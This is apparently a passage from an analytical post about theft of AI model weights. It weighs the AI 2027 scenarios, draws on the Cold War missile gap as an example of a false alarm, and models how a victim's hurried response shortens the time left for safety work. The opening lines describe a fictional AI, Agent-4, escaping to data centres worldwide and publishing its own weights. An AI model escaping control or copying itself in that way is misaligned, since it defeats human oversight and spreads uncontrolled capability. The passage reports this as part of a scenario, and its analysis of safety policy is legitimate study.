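The copy also does great harm in this scenario without any American response. Agent-4 escapes from DeepCent's computers to other data centres around the world, then publishes its own weights so that any government with enough chips can run it.

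Both scenarios are arguments about what could happen rather than evidence of what would. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the group still chose what each character did. The second scenario also assumes a more competent American government and slightly easier safety research, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of noticing a theft.

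*AI 2027* assumed that China had about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 10 per cent. It was less accurate about how much of that power China would put in one place. The scenario has millions of chips at DeepCent's main site by 2027, whereas Horinger, one of the largest sites in China, had about 113,000 in November 2026. DeepCent also has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, a much smaller disadvantage than Parrack estimates for a real Chinese laboratory. If a real thief fell behind faster than DeepCent does, the argument that a pause would give it the lead would be weaker by the time anyone considered a pause.

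### A false alarm: the missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is an example of a false alarm, although it involved no theft. Many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range missiles, and their government built more weapons partly as a result.

The fear began with real Soviet advances. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same kind of rocket. American intelligence knew little about how many missiles would follow, but in August 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

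President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he wanted to keep the flights secret. He still ordered more missiles, brought forward the first missile submarines and agreed to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won the 1960 election. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress to raise the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles.

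By September, photographs from the new Corona satellites had reduced the official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now think there were only a few, while the United States already had dozens of long-range missiles.

The correction didn't reverse the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 Polaris missiles. That September, McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He added that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By the end of 1969 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

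Fear of a surprise attack also led the United States to take more risks. The air force began keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that Soviet missiles could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro. An engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

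The false belief was one of several causes of the missile buildup. The air force wanted thousands of Minuteman missiles for its own reasons, Kennedy had promised a stronger defence, and Eisenhower had already planned a large force. McNamara blamed poor information, but he was explaining his own decisions. Still, a mistaken belief about a rival's strength helped to produce weapons that lasted for decades after the mistake was discovered.

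A false alarm about stolen weights might be harder to correct than one about missiles, because governments can count launchers by satellite but can't count copies of a file. However, a developer can return to its old testing schedule in a week, whereas a government that has paid for a missile factory has a strong incentive to use it.

### When the two effects feed each other

One objection is that the two effects can't be separated, because each side reacts to the other. The victim speeds up because the thief has the copy, and the thief then uses the copy more urgently because the victim has sped up.

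The same formula can include this kind of reaction. When the victim noticed the theft and sped up to 1.1, its lead was 2.7 months. If the thief responds by raising its speed from 0.9 to 1, the lead drops to 2.1 months, the same as if the victim had never noticed. But both sides have now made 0.6 months more progress than they would have, which leaves everyone less time to make the models safe.

The thief's extra speed counts as part of the response effect, because it would not have happened without the discovery. A false alarm could produce the same cycle. If an innocent rival saw the victim speeding up and sped up from 0.8 to 0.9 itself, the lead would return to 7.2 months, the same as without the alarm, but both sides would again be 0.6 months further along. The missile gap followed a similar course over a longer period. The United States gained a large advantage, then lost it when the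 Soviet Union built up in response.

The effects of the response are harder to separate from those of the stolen copy when the thief's use of the copy would have provoked the victim anyway. Suppose a rival steals a model in March, the victim discovers this in June, and the rival would have released an impressive new model in September. If the victim had never noticed the theft, it might have panicked in September instead. In that case, the discovery only causes the panic to start three months earlier and changes what the victim does because it blames a theft. For example, the victim might impose sanctions on a thief but would have less reason to punish an honest competitor. Estimates that assume the victim would otherwise have stayed calm are therefore likely to overstate the effect of the response.

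The thief may be morally to blame for everything that follows, but the effects of the stolen copy and of the victim's response have different remedies. Better security would prevent the effects of the copy and any response to a real theft, but not a response to a false alarm. More sensitive monitoring might even produce more false alarms. Only the victim can limit its own response, for instance by deciding in advance which safety tests it will keep even if it believes a rival has its best model.
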